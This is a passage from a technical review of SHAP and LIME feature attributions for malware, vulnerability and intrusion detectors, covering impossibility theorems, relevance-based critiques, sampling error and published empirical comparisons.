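Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single feature in which the Shapley value is a poor guide to changing the output. Their model is $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and the output at $x=1$ is 2, so the efficiency axiom alone gives $x$ a Shapley value of 2. Someone who wants a higher output might take this positive value as a reason to increase $x$, but the output peaks at $x=1$, so any change would lower it.

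SHAP gives each of the $d$ features in their product model, mentioned earlier, the same share, $f(x)/d$. The features are independent and average zero, so the expected product is zero unless the coalition includes every feature, which makes the features interchangeable. With three features with values 10, 1 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each feature gets a third. Yet adding 0.1 to the first feature raises the product by 1%, while adding 0.1 to the third doubles it.

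Equal shares are arguably right for proportional changes, since doubling any of the three features doubles the product, but the analyst can't tell from the attributions which kind of change they describe. The example also requires the features to have averages of zero. Developers often rescale neural network inputs this way, but tree ensembles don't need it.

### Guessing a detector's behaviour from its attributions

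*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this backward reasoning can be no better than guessing. The paper treats the reasoning as a hypothesis test, in which the analyst has to use the attributions to answer a yes/no question about the detector, such as whether a small increase in entropy would raise this file's score.

Sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when the truth is yes, and specificity is the probability of answering no when the truth is no. Both are worst cases over all the detectors that the analyst considers possible. A perfect test would score 1 on both. The theorem says that for any attribution method that is complete (their word for efficient) and linear,

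$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

An analyst who ignores the attributions and says yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are continuous, or discrete with enough possible values, so that a feature can move well outside the small range that the question is about. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough that behaviour inside that range does not determine behaviour outside it. Neural networks easily meet this second condition.

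Three invented detectors that use only entropy illustrate the construction. The file being explained has an entropy of 7, and the background data contain equal numbers of files with entropies of 3, 5, 7 and 7.4.

| Detector | Score at 3 | Score at 5 | Score at 7 (the file) | Score at 7.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Flat | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
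| Falling | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

If an attacker raises the file's entropy from 7 to 7.4, the score rises, stays the same or falls, depending on the detector. But interventional SHAP attributes 0.3 to entropy and zero to every other feature in all three cases. Suppose an analyst who sees these attributions says "rising" with probability $p$. The analyst's sensitivity is then at most $p$, because the detector may be one whose score rises, and the specificity is at most $1-p$, because it may be one whose score falls. Their sum is therefore at most 1.

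With several features, we can build each detector as a sum of single-feature functions. We choose how each function behaves near the file, then adjust its values elsewhere until the averages match.

The same method can change the attributions without changing the detector's behaviour near the file. If the rising detector instead scored 0.95 at entropies of 3 and 5, its average would be 0.9 and entropy's attribution would be −0.1, even though the score would still rise between 7 and 7.4.

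Efficiency makes this possible. It forces the attributions to add up to the file's score minus the average, and that average includes scores for files irrelevant to the question. Linearity lets us treat the features one at a time, provided that only entropy gets credit for a function of entropy alone. For interventional SHAP, the dummy axiom ensures this. Efficiency and additivity would not be enough without that separation. For example, a rule that gave entropy the slope of the score and some other feature the rest of the total would satisfy both axioms and still distinguish the rising detector from the falling one.

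Real detectors leave less room for these adjustments if their scores must lie between 0 and 1. If only a tenth of the background files fall outside the range, changing their scores can move the average by at most 0.1. An analyst can therefore make the construction harder by using background files similar to the one being explained. This limit disappears if the analyst explains log odds, which are unbounded.

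### LIME and the slope

Bilodeau and colleagues classify LIME as neither complete nor linear, so the theorem does not cover it. The idealised LIME discussed earlier is linear but not efficient, so the theorem does not cover it either.

LIME's default version for tabular data cannot answer the question either. If each of the four entropy values in the table has its own bin, it compares the file's score with the average of the other three scores. For the rising detector this gives $0.8-(0.1+0.2+0.9)/3=0.4$, and the flat and falling detectors also give 0.4. LIME fails for almost the same reason as SHAP, because its copies of the file include some with entropies of 3 and 5.

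A method that looks only at entropies just above 7, such as the slope of the score or a version of LIME that makes only small random changes, would distinguish the three detectors. But a slope gives little information about files further away. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an explanation narrows down a model's predictions for other inputs. The paper starts with all the models that fit what the user already knows, including the prediction for this input, and discards those that would have received a different explanation. It calls the explanation informative if, with positive probability, the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of inputs than the full set could. This is a weak requirement, since ruling out a single pattern can be enough.

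Slopes fail even this test if the model could be any differentiable function, because a curve can have the required slope at one point and then bend in any direction. Slopes become informative if the user knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small. Günther and colleagues count LIME as a variant of the slope, although that description is a poor fit for LIME's default tabular version, which groups feature values into bins.

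SHAP attributions have been proved uninformative when the model could be any decision tree, but informative when the tree must be shallow. For example, if a tree can have only one split and interventional SHAP gives entropy a non-zero value, the tree must have split on entropy, so it ignores every other feature. A tree of unlimited depth can always use more splits to change its predictions elsewhere without changing the attributions.

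Malware detectors often add up the outputs of hundreds of shallow trees. The sum is equivalent to one very deep tree, so limiting each tree's depth doesn't by itself make SHAP informative about the whole detector. Explaining more files doesn't necessarily help either, because the negative results extend to any finite number of explanations.

### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained neural networks behave better than the models in the proof. One task was recourse, which here means using the attributions to work out which way to move a feature to get a better outcome. The other was recognising spurious features by determining whether the network's output was sensitive to a feature at all.

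LIME and plain gradients beat SHAP in some of these comparisons, and in others every method was close to chance. SHAP therefore fails on more than just contrived models. But a method that beats SHAP on one task may still be useless on another, so the results don't show that LIME is better in general. They also come from neural networks, which makes them weaker evidence about the tree ensembles that many malware detectors use.

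Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly once the analyst has a definite question, because repeated evaluations can outperform complicated attribution methods. To find out whether a small increase in entropy raises the score, the analyst can change the entropy value and run the detector again. For the detectors in the table, a single run at 7.4 gives the answer. KernelSHAP also runs the detector on altered inputs, usually many more of them, but it then averages the results, and the comparison that the analyst wanted is lost.

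The direct approach requires the analyst to know what to ask. Someone looking at an unfamiliar alert may have 2,568 features and no particular question, and Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values might help guide an investigation. But the analyst should then check the suggested feature by running the detector, whichever method suggested it.

### Byte entropy and permissions

The theorem applies most directly to security features with many possible values, such as byte entropies, byte frequencies and section sizes, because its proof relies on changing scores at values far from the file's own. Many Android malware detectors instead use permissions, which an app either requests or does not, so there is no third, more distant value at which to change scores.

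Suppose requesting a certain permission adds 0.4 to an app's score regardless of its other features, and a quarter of the background apps request it. For an app that requests it, interventional SHAP assigns the permission a value of $0.75\times0.4=0.3$. The sign is right, and an analyst who knows the background data can recover the 0.4 exactly.

This works only because the permission has the same effect in every app. In an earlier example, a yes/no indicator raised the score only in files without high entropy. It still got a Shapley value of 0.1 in a file with high entropy, where removing it would have raised the score. The Shapley value of a yes/no feature can therefore mislead an analyst when the feature interacts with others, even if the theorem's construction does not apply to it.

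The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that a rich class contains detectors that SHAP can't distinguish, but not how often training produces them. An analyst who knows more about the detector can rule out some possibilities. For instance, developers can train tree ensembles whose score never falls when a chosen feature rises. If they do this for entropy, the falling detector is impossible, but SHAP still can't distinguish the rising detector from the flat one.

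### Which features could change the verdict

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their co-authors have developed a different criticism that also applies to yes/no features. They start from sets of features that are sufficient for a prediction. If $\pi$ is the model's prediction and $v$ is the input being explained, a set $S$ is sufficient when

$$x_S=v_S\;\Rightarrow\;\pi(x)=\pi(v)\quad\text{for every possible input }x$$

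In other words, fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any member makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

The original example detector adds 0.6 for A, B or both and 0.2 for C. If it flags files that score at least 0.5, high entropy (A) alone is enough to flag a file, and so is an odd section name (B). The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {A} and {B}, so C, the suspicious import, is irrelevant to the verdict.

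*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) connects this definition to evasion. It proves that a feature is relevant exactly when it appears in at least one set of changes that alters the prediction and contains no unnecessary change. To get the example file past the detector, an attacker has to remove A and B but can leave C alone.

SHAP values don't follow this distinction between relevant and irrelevant features. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give a model with two yes/no features. Its output is 1 whenever the first feature is present. If that feature is absent, the output is $1+2\alpha$ with the second feature and $1-6\alpha$ without it, for any nonzero $\alpha$. When an input has both features, the relevant first feature has a SHAP value of 0 and the irrelevant second feature has a SHAP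 value of $\alpha$.

We can turn this into a detector by setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 and subtracting 0.3 from every output. The table shows the result for indicators A and B. The last column gives each coalition's value when all four kinds of file are equally common in the background data.

| Indicators present | Detector's score | Value of the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 |
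| B | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A, B | 0.7 | 0.7 |

For a file with both indicators, fixing A guarantees a score of 0.7, so {A} is the only minimal sufficient set for that score. But adding A raises the coalition's value by 0.1 if B is absent and lowers it by 0.1 if B is present, so A's Shapley value is 0. Adding B raises the value by 0.2 if A is absent and doesn't change it if A is present, so B's Shapley value is 0.1.

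None of this violates the axioms. The dummy axiom requires a value of zero for any feature that never makes a difference, but other features can also get zero. Here, A gets zero because its two effects cancel out.

SHAP values misrepresent feature relevance in other models too. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a tree with three features in which the only relevant one has a SHAP value of 0 and the two irrelevant ones have values of about 0.083 and −0.5. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), an irrelevant feature of a decision tree has the largest absolute SHAP value. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) concludes that Shapley values need not correlate at all with relevance.

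Some early examples treated class labels as numbers, so that class 7 counted as seven times class 1, which makes an average score hard to interpret. Létoffé and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by proving similar results for classifiers whose inputs and output are all yes/no. For any number of features from four up, at least one such classifier has an input for which an irrelevant feature gets the largest SHAP value. The failures can also occur in smooth models and in models whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate.

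On the detector in the table, the idealised LIME with $s=1$ also ranks the irrelevant indicator, B, first, with a coefficient of 0.054 against −0.046 for A. It ranks A first only when $s$ is below about 0.91, and B's coefficient is never exactly zero. A criticism of SHAP based on relevance is therefore not automatically an argument for LIME.

### Was SHAP meant to answer these questions?

A defender of SHAP could reply that it was not designed to show which way to change a feature or which features guarantee a verdict. It divides the difference between a file's score and the average score among the features, and does so correctly in every example above. Kumar and colleagues themselves note that Shapley methods are not explicitly meant to guide action.

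Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate a version of this reply, that SHAP and relevance measure different things. They answer that a feature with no role in keeping or changing the prediction should get no importance, and that a large SHAP value for such a feature will mislead people. Their answer is persuasive if the analyst wants to know what an attacker must change to alter the verdict.

It is less persuasive if the analyst wants to know what evidence led to the detector's verdict. Suppose a detector flags every file that has high entropy or lacks a valid signature. It flags a signed file with high entropy, and only the entropy is relevant to that verdict. If the two properties are independent and each occurs in half of the background files, interventional SHAP assigns 0.375 to the entropy and −0.125 to the signature. The negative value makes sense because a valid signature makes files less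 likely to be flagged on average, although it did not prevent this file from being flagged. An attacker who removes the high entropy to evade detection also needs to keep the signature.

Relevance also depends on whether the prediction being explained is the exact score or the verdict. In the two-indicator detector, B is irrelevant to the exact score of 0.7. But if the detector flags files that score at least 0.5, B alone guarantees that the file will be flagged, so B is relevant to the verdict. Removing only A would raise the score to 0.9, and an attacker has to remove both indicators to evade the detector. Giving B some credit is therefore not misleading, although the SHAP value of zero for A still is.

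### Keeping the formula and changing the game

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, do not conclude that we should abandon Shapley values. They blame the value function and propose to replace the expected score with

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }S\text{ is sufficient for the prediction}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The new game uses the same Shapley formula. An irrelevant feature can never turn an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so it is a dummy in this game and gets zero. A relevant feature turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one at least once, when it completes a minimal sufficient set, and adding it never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so its value is positive. For the exact score of the two-indicator detector, A gets 1 and B gets 0.

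The repair makes zeros meaningful, but it discards other information. The values can't be negative, so a valid signature can't count as evidence against malware. They always add up to 1, whether the detector gave the file a score of 0.51 or 0.99. Sufficiency also has to hold for every combination of feature values, including those no real program could have. One strange score on such a combination can therefore make a set of features insufficient, whereas interventional SHAP would average that score with many others.

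Checking every possible input is also impractical for complex models, so Marques-Silva and colleagues wrote a program, nuSHAP, that can check sufficiency on a sample of inputs instead. The guarantee then covers only the sample, and a set of features can pass just because the sample contains no counterexample.

In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with those of the SHAP package on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. They used 50 inputs from each tabular dataset and 20 digits, and gave nuSHAP the same samples that SHAP drew. They scored agreement on the top five features from 0 to 1, with most weight on the first few. The average score was 0.84 on a flower dataset with four features, about 0.4 on a spam dataset with 57, and 0 on the digits.

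The paper describes this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the smaller datasets. The low agreement elsewhere shows that the two value functions often produce different rankings in practice. It doesn't show that SHAP's rankings are wrong unless we already accept sufficiency as the standard.

With the new value function, the analyst must also choose what a set has to guarantee, and this choice can reverse the ranking. For the original detector and a file with A, B and C, the set could have to guarantee that the file is flagged (a score of at least 0.5) or that it gets its exact score of 0.8.

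| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, blank baseline | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Idealised LIME, $s=1$ | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.200 |
| Repaired SHAP, verdict | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Repaired SHAP, exact score | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |

Either A or B alone guarantees the verdict, so they share the credit and C gets none. Guaranteeing the exact score requires C together with A or B. This is Shapley's glove market again, with C as the right glove, so C gets two thirds of the credit. Both attributions satisfy all four axioms, but the one for the verdict ranks A and B above C, as SHAP does, while the one for the exact score ranks C first, as LIME does.

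## Comparisons on malware, vulnerability and intrusion classifiers

Several research groups have tested SHAP and LIME on security classifiers instead of arguing from axioms. LIME often scored higher, though usually more because of sampling and test design than because of the Shapley value itself.

### Six methods on four detectors

Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four published detectors, all of them neural networks.

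| Detector | What it examines | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android apps | thousands of yes/no features, such as requested permissions |
| Mimicus+ | PDF documents | 135 features of the document's structure |
| DAMD | Android apps | the app's raw instructions, up to about 520,000 of them |
| VulDeePecker | C and C++ source code | snippets of 50 tokens |

They explained the detectors' decisions with six methods. LIME, KernelSHAP and LEMNA (a method designed for security that fits a mixture of linear models) only need to query the detector. The other three use the network's internals: plain gradients, integrated gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the layers.

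The methods' top-ten feature lists differed considerably, and on VulDeePecker no two were the same. To decide between the methods, Warnecke and colleagues ran their deletion test, removing one feature after another, and calculated the area under the curve of the remaining score. A smaller area is better because it means the score fell sooner.

| Detector | LIME | SHAP | LEMNA | Gradients | Integrated gradients | LRP |
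|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.580 | 0.891 | 0.656 | 0.472 | 0.446 | 0.474 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.257 | 0.565 | 0.405 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.213 |
| DAMD | 0.919 | 0.966 | 0.983 | 0.858 | 0.499 | 0.504 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.571 | 0.869 | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.574 | 0.625 |

SHAP did worse than LIME on all four detectors and came last on three. The DAMD scores are weak evidence of which is better, because both methods barely changed the detector's score. LIME used only 500 perturbed copies to explain apps of up to 520,000 instructions, or about one copy per thousand instructions for the largest apps.

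These results are weaker evidence against the axioms than they appear, because methods with an axiomatic defence finished both first and last. Integrated gradients, which did best, also satisfies efficiency and is the only method that satisfies a slightly different list of axioms. One practical difference is that integrated gradients is a fixed calculation, while KernelSHAP relies on random samples.

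### Baselines and sampling error

A deletion test needs its own value function, because something has to replace each deleted feature. Warnecke and colleagues used zero for Drebin+ and Mimicus+, an instruction that does nothing for DAMD, and a vector of zeros for VulDeePecker. A zero in Drebin+ can mean that the app doesn't request a certain permission, which is realistic. But a vector of zeros doesn't correspond to any token a programmer could write, so VulDeePecker's output for it may be an accident of training.

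An explanation method is at a disadvantage if it fills in absent features differently from the test, but this probably doesn't explain SHAP's poor scores on Drebin+ and Mimicus+. According to Warnecke and colleagues, LIME and SHAP both perturb the input by setting random entries to zero, which is the same replacement the test used in both cases.

The test isn't obviously biased against exact Shapley values either. On the example detector with three indicators, deleting the indicators in SHAP's order leaves an average score of 0.33 over one, two and three deletions. This is better than the 0.40 left by deleting them in the order given by the idealised LIME with $s=1$.

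A more likely cause is estimation error. KernelSHAP runs its regression on a sample of coalitions, and the resulting estimates may not satisfy all the axioms. If the example detector had another indicator, D, which it ignores, the sample might contain only A alone, B alone and C alone. These coalitions score 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, so the regression would give A, B and C those values. They add up to 1.4, but KernelSHAP forces the total to be 0.8, so D would get −0.6. The estimate would satisfy efficiency but give an ignored feature an attribution as large in magnitude as any other. Symmetry can fail too. Without D, a sample of A alone and C alone would give A 0.6 and B 0.

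Real runs sample many more coalitions, but they also have many more features to estimate. The error shrinks slowly, as we can see from a simpler estimator that averages each feature's credit over random arrival orders. In any one order, A gets either 0.6 or nothing, with equal probability. The standard error after $m$ orders is therefore

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The exact values are 0.3 for A and 0.2 for C, but after four sampled orders the estimate for A has a 5/16 chance of being lower than the estimate for C. Reducing the standard error to half the gap between A and C takes 36 orders. If the tenth and eleventh features on a list were only 0.001 apart and varied as much as A does, it would take 360,000 orders.

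Warnecke and colleagues measured this instability by running each method three times on the same inputs and computing the overlap between the top ten features, or the top 50 for DAMD.

| Detector | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.480 | 0.257 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.446 | 0.411 |
| DAMD | 0.040 | 0.007 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.446 | 0.440 |

Exact Shapley values for a fixed game don't change between runs, so the top features from two runs would overlap completely, apart from ties. But two SHAP runs shared, on average, fewer than three of their top ten features on Drebin+ and fewer than one of their top 50 on DAMD. The deletion test therefore scored very noisy lists, and its poor results don't show how the exact values would have done.

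Noise may not be the whole explanation. On Mimicus+ and VulDeePecker, LIME was hardly more stable than SHAP, yet its deletion scores were much better. This version of LIME had a penalty that pushes weak coefficients towards zero, which may have kept a few important features near the top while the rest of the list varied. The overlap scores can't show whether this happened, because they weight all ten places equally.

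More samples might have helped SHAP. Warnecke and colleagues report the number of perturbations for LIME but not for SHAP, so we don't know how close SHAP's estimates were to convergence. SHAP was already slower, taking about 9 seconds per app on Drebin+ compared with 0.03 seconds for LIME. The paper advises analysts who can't access a network's internals to use LIME. This is reasonable advice for the two programs as tested, but the experiment doesn't test the axioms.

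### An explanation made of zeros

For one benign Android app, SHAP gave every feature an attribution of zero. For the same classification, plain gradients highlighted the touchscreen, the internet permission and the app's entry in the launcher. Warnecke and colleagues attribute SHAP's zeros to the random perturbations, which failed to change the app's label, so the regression had no variation in the labels to fit.

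"Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security" calls a method complete if it can produce a usable explanation for every possible input. This is unrelated to the efficiency axiom, which is also called completeness. The paper tests whether at least 5% of an app's perturbed copies receive the opposite label. About two thirds of the apps in the Drebin+ data fail this test, so methods that rely on random perturbations, including LIME, can't explain them properly. Almost all of these apps are benign. A few features can make an app look malicious, so removing features at random often changes a malicious app's label to benign but rarely changes a benign app's label.

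Whether the zeros are a mistake depends on the game. If $v(S)$ is the label, and the app would still be benign after the removal of any set of features, then every feature is a dummy and the axioms require the zeros, even though they are useless as an explanation. But the sample may have missed a rare combination of features whose removal would change the label, in which case the zeros are an estimation error. If $v(S)$ is instead the detector's score, and the app's score differs even slightly from an empty app's, efficiency rules out the zeros.

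An analyst can often avoid the problem by explaining the score instead of the label, because the score usually changes even when the label doesn't. The axioms don't favor either game, but trying to explain a few benign files will soon give the analyst a reason to prefer the score.

### Tests on Android malware

LIME also did well in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, a comparison by Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020). They trained random forests (ensembles of decision trees) on five collections of Android malware. Each app had 295 yes/no features, such as permissions and calls to system functions. The two tasks were separating malware from benign apps and identifying the malware's family. They tested LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, and two methods that explain a decision with rules instead of numbers, Anchor and LORE.

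The average overlap among the five methods' explanations stayed below 0.3. For one app that Fan and colleagues show in full, the top five features from LIME and SHAP share only the permission to read text messages, which LIME scores at 0.011 and SHAP at −0.085. An analyst should check that both tools are explaining the same class before interpreting the signs, because in a two-class classifier the attributions for "benign" are those for "malicious" with every sign reversed.

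Fan and colleagues scored the methods on three criteria.

| Criterion | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | overlap between explanations of nearly identical forests | LIME and SHAP both around 0.85, with LIME slightly ahead |
| Robustness | overlap within a predicted family minus overlap with other families | 0.611 for LIME and 0.354 for SHAP on one collection |
| Effectiveness | how often flipping the top features changes the label | LIME first; SHAP fourth of five for detection and second for families |

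The stability scores are much higher than those of Warnecke and colleagues, even though the explained forests also differed slightly, with between 98 and 101 trees. The number of samples may matter more than the number of features. The LIME package draws 5,000 copies by default, ten times as many as Warnecke and colleagues used. Having fewer features can't be the main reason, because Mimicus+ has only 135.

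The robustness score is higher when a method names the same features throughout a malware family. That is a good property if the classifier recognises every member by the same signs. If it recognises some members by their permissions and others by their function calls, a faithful method should explain them differently and will score lower as a result. SHAP's score ranged from 0.097 for one family to 0.875 for another, and we can't tell how much of that variation comes from the classifier.

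Effectiveness is closer to a deletion test, but flipping a feature can also add something that the app lacked. The treatment of signs is another problem. In the example that Fan and colleagues show, the features are ranked by absolute size, and three of SHAP's top five have negative values, compared with one of LIME's. Flipping a feature that counts against a malicious verdict should make the app look more malicious, so it can't help to change the verdict. SHAP therefore scores lower for reporting evidence on both sides. A fairer test would flip only the features that support the verdict.

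Fan and colleagues nevertheless attribute what they call SHAP's relatively high stability and effectiveness to local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Their results don't support this explanation. LIME doesn't satisfy local accuracy, yet it matched or beat SHAP on every criterion. Fan and colleagues repeated the tests with three other kinds of classifier and got nearly the same ranking of methods, so LIME's advantage wasn't limited to random forests.

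### PDF files and conflicting measures of stability

*SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022), a review of explanation methods in security, scored eight methods on classifiers for system logs, PDF malware and manipulated images. The table gives some of the average results for SHAP and LIME.

| Measure | Better if | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | higher | 0.217 | 0.171 |
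| Monotonicity | higher | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Continuity | lower | 14.665 | 8.747 |
| Max-sensitivity | lower | 0.249 | 0.390 |
| Sparsity | higher | 0.562 | 0.426 |

Continuity and max-sensitivity both measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, but SHAP scores better on one and LIME on the other. Continuity compares the change in the explanation with the change in the input, so its value can be very large when two almost identical inputs get modestly different explanations. Random sampling causes such differences. A researcher who reported only one measure could call either method more stable, depending on the measure.

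The faithfulness measure is the correlation between a feature's attribution and the fall in the classifier's output when that feature changes. SHAP and LIME scored poorly on it compared with integrated gradients, which scored 0.777. Occlusion, which replaces features with a baseline value and uses the change in output as the attribution, scored 0.676, although Bhusal and colleagues judged its explanations to be poor. Its high score is unsurprising, because its attributions are calculated in almost the same way as the output changes they are compared with.

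For the PDF detector, LIME and SHAP shared three of their top ten features. LIME put a count of JavaScript elements first, while SHAP put the positions of images near the top and didn't list JavaScript. JavaScript is a strong sign of malware in this dataset, since Warnecke and colleagues found it in 88% of the malicious documents and only 6% of the benign ones. But a security expert whom Bhusal and colleagues interviewed wanted the image positions at the top.

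Neither the JavaScript figures nor the expert's preference shows what the network used. Agreement with integrated gradients is somewhat better evidence, because that method uses the network's internals and scored highest for faithfulness. Integrated gradients shared six of its top ten features with SHAP and only one with LIME. SHAP may therefore have better identified what this detector used, despite its lower average score for faithfulness.

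### Intrusion alerts

A more recent comparison, *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, used real alerts from the security operations centre of Tallinn University of Technology. Researchers trained a neural network to separate important alerts from irrelevant ones, and it classified more than 99% of the test alerts correctly. They then explained its decisions on 2,000 alerts with four methods, including DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity on an alert with that on a reference input.

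| Measure | Better if | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | higher | 0.421 | 0.396 | 0.756 |
| Monotonicity | higher | 59.55% | 64.45% | 78.35% |
| Max-sensitivity | lower | 0.362 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Match with analysts' features | higher | 0.525 | 0.474 | 0.675 |

To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced random sets of features with baseline values and correlated the sum of those features' attributions with the change in the output. LIME's lead over SHAP is statistically significant, but with 2,000 alerts even small differences can be. The lead is 0.025, while the standard deviations across alerts were 0.18 for LIME and 0.29 for SHAP, so the average gives little reason to prefer LIME for any particular alert.

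SHAP did much better on max-sensitivity. Part of LIME's score of 0.362 must be noise from the random copies it makes of each input. The researchers used DeepExplainer, a version of SHAP for neural networks that, unlike KernelSHAP, doesn't sample coalitions. Some of SHAP's advantage therefore comes from how the software computes attributions.

SHAP and DeepLIFT are closely related, but their faithfulness scores differ by 0.36, far more than those of SHAP and LIME. SHAP's DeepExplainer adapts DeepLIFT to compare the input with a set of background examples instead of a single reference. Both methods are designed to make the attributions add up to the difference from the reference score, so efficiency can't explain the gap, but the choice of reference might. If the test replaced features with the same values that DeepLIFT used as its reference, it favoured DeepLIFT.

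For the last row of the table, the centre's analysts named five features they consider important, such as how often the signature behind an alert normally fires. LIME recovered about 2.6 of the five on average and SHAP about 2.4. This overlap is useful if the explanations are meant to resemble the analysts' reasoning, but it doesn't measure faithfulness, because an accurate network can rely on features that no analyst would have chosen.

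### SHAP and sufficient sets on 5G networks

In *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) left out LIME because another comparison had rated SHAP more highly. But they borrow two of their measures from Warnecke and colleagues, whose deletion scores favour LIME over SHAP. The 5G study is still relevant because it bears on the complaint that a feature can have a large SHAP value without being needed for the classifier's verdict.

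One study compared SHAP's tree explainer with VoTE-XAI on 268 correctly detected attacks from three 5G datasets with up to 478 features. VoTE-XAI searches for a minimal sufficient set by starting with all of an input's features and discarding each one that isn't needed to guarantee a tree ensemble's prediction. SHAP's tree explainer works from the structure of the trees, so its results don't have KernelSHAP's sampling noise.

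SHAP and VoTE-XAI selected very different features overall, but VoTE-XAI included all of SHAP's top-ranked ones. A feature that belongs to a minimal sufficient set is relevant in Huang and Marques-Silva's sense, so these alerts don't seem to resemble their invented classifiers, in which an irrelevant feature has the largest SHAP value. This is reassuring for analysts who read only the top of a SHAP list. But the result comes from a few hundred alerts and one kind of model, and it doesn't cover relevant features that SHAP ranks low.

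Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani also found that VoTE-XAI's explanations contained fewer features than SHAP's, but much of the difference comes from how they counted. For SHAP they counted every feature with a positive attribution, however small, while for VoTE-XAI they counted the features in one minimal set. SHAP assigns some attribution to almost every feature that affects the score, so its count was bound to be higher. An analyst who looks only at SHAP's top five features also has a short explanation, though without VoTE-XAI's guarantee.

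### The 91.4% agreement rate

The comparisons so far suggest that SHAP and LIME often disagree, so a report of near-agreement deserves a closer look. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Pandey, Singh and Pathak, 2026) describes a system that monitors access to Amazon's cloud services and flags sessions in which someone may be using stolen credentials. The paper reports that SHAP and LIME agreed on the three most influential features in 91.4% of 500 high-risk cases.

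However, Pandey and colleagues applied the two methods to different models. They used SHAP on an ensemble of decision trees trained with XGBoost, and LIME on an isolation forest, which learns what normal sessions look like and flags those that differ. They state that SHAP's tree explainer couldn't handle the isolation forest, and they don't describe any other way of getting SHAP values for it. The 91.4% therefore seems to compare SHAP's explanations of one model with LIME's explanations of another. KernelSHAP needs only a model's outputs, so they could have compared the methods directly on the isolation forest.

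Agreement was also unusually easy to achieve because the data were synthetic and had only eight features. Pandey and colleagues labelled the sessions by ranges of a risk score that was mostly a weighted sum of those features. The three features with the largest weights (IP reputation, login time and request rate) were also the three that SHAP ranked highest overall. If a score is a simple sum, SHAP and the idealised LIME give identical attributions when they fill in absent features the same way. Methods can agree on such data even if they would disagree about a malware detector that reacts to combinations of features.

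Most of the disagreements were between features with nearly equal SHAP values. These are the least worrying disagreements, because a small change in either attribution can swap the features' ranks. Overlap scores treat them like any other mismatch. Reporting how far apart the disputed features were, and how much their attributions vary between runs of the same method, would be more informative.

### Choosing a test

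Tests can answer some questions that the axioms can't. Running SHAP several times shows whether its estimates are precise enough to rank the features, which the axioms can't show because they concern exact values. A deletion test can show which of two rankings identifies top features whose removal lowers the score more. An analyst studying how an attacker could evade the detector needs to know this, provided that the attacker could make those removals without breaking the program. The analyst can then also search directly for the removals that lower the score most, and ignore both rankings if the search finds a better set.

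The same test is much less relevant to an analyst who wants to account for the whole score. SHAP does worse than a narrow LIME after one deletion on the example detector, but that doesn't mean it accounts for the score badly.

The choice of measure can favour a method before anyone has run the experiment:

| Measure | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Score after one deletion | methods that put most weight on small changes |
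| Correlation with single-feature changes | occlusion, which computes nearly the same quantity |
| Deletion to a fixed baseline | methods that use the same baseline |
| Number of features with any credit | minimal sufficient sets |
| Match with experts' features | methods that name what experts expect, whatever the model uses |

Researchers could test the weighting of coalitions separately from the software. An EMBER-style malware detector has thousands of features, but they fall into a few natural groups, such as headers, sections, imports and strings. Ten groups form only 1,024 coalitions, so researchers could score them all for one file and calculate the exact Shapley values and idealised LIME coefficients. Both methods would then use the same value function, without sampling error. None of the comparisons of LIME and SHAP described here did this.

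Such a test would give attributions for whole groups, so it wouldn't show which imported function mattered. But it would show whether a disagreement comes from the methods themselves or from how the software estimates them. If the exact rankings agree and the software's rankings don't, the analyst needs more samples or different settings. If the exact rankings still differ, more computing won't resolve the disagreement, and the analyst has to decide whether they care more about small edits to the file or about the score as a whole.

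## What the axioms guarantee when the classifier may be tampered with

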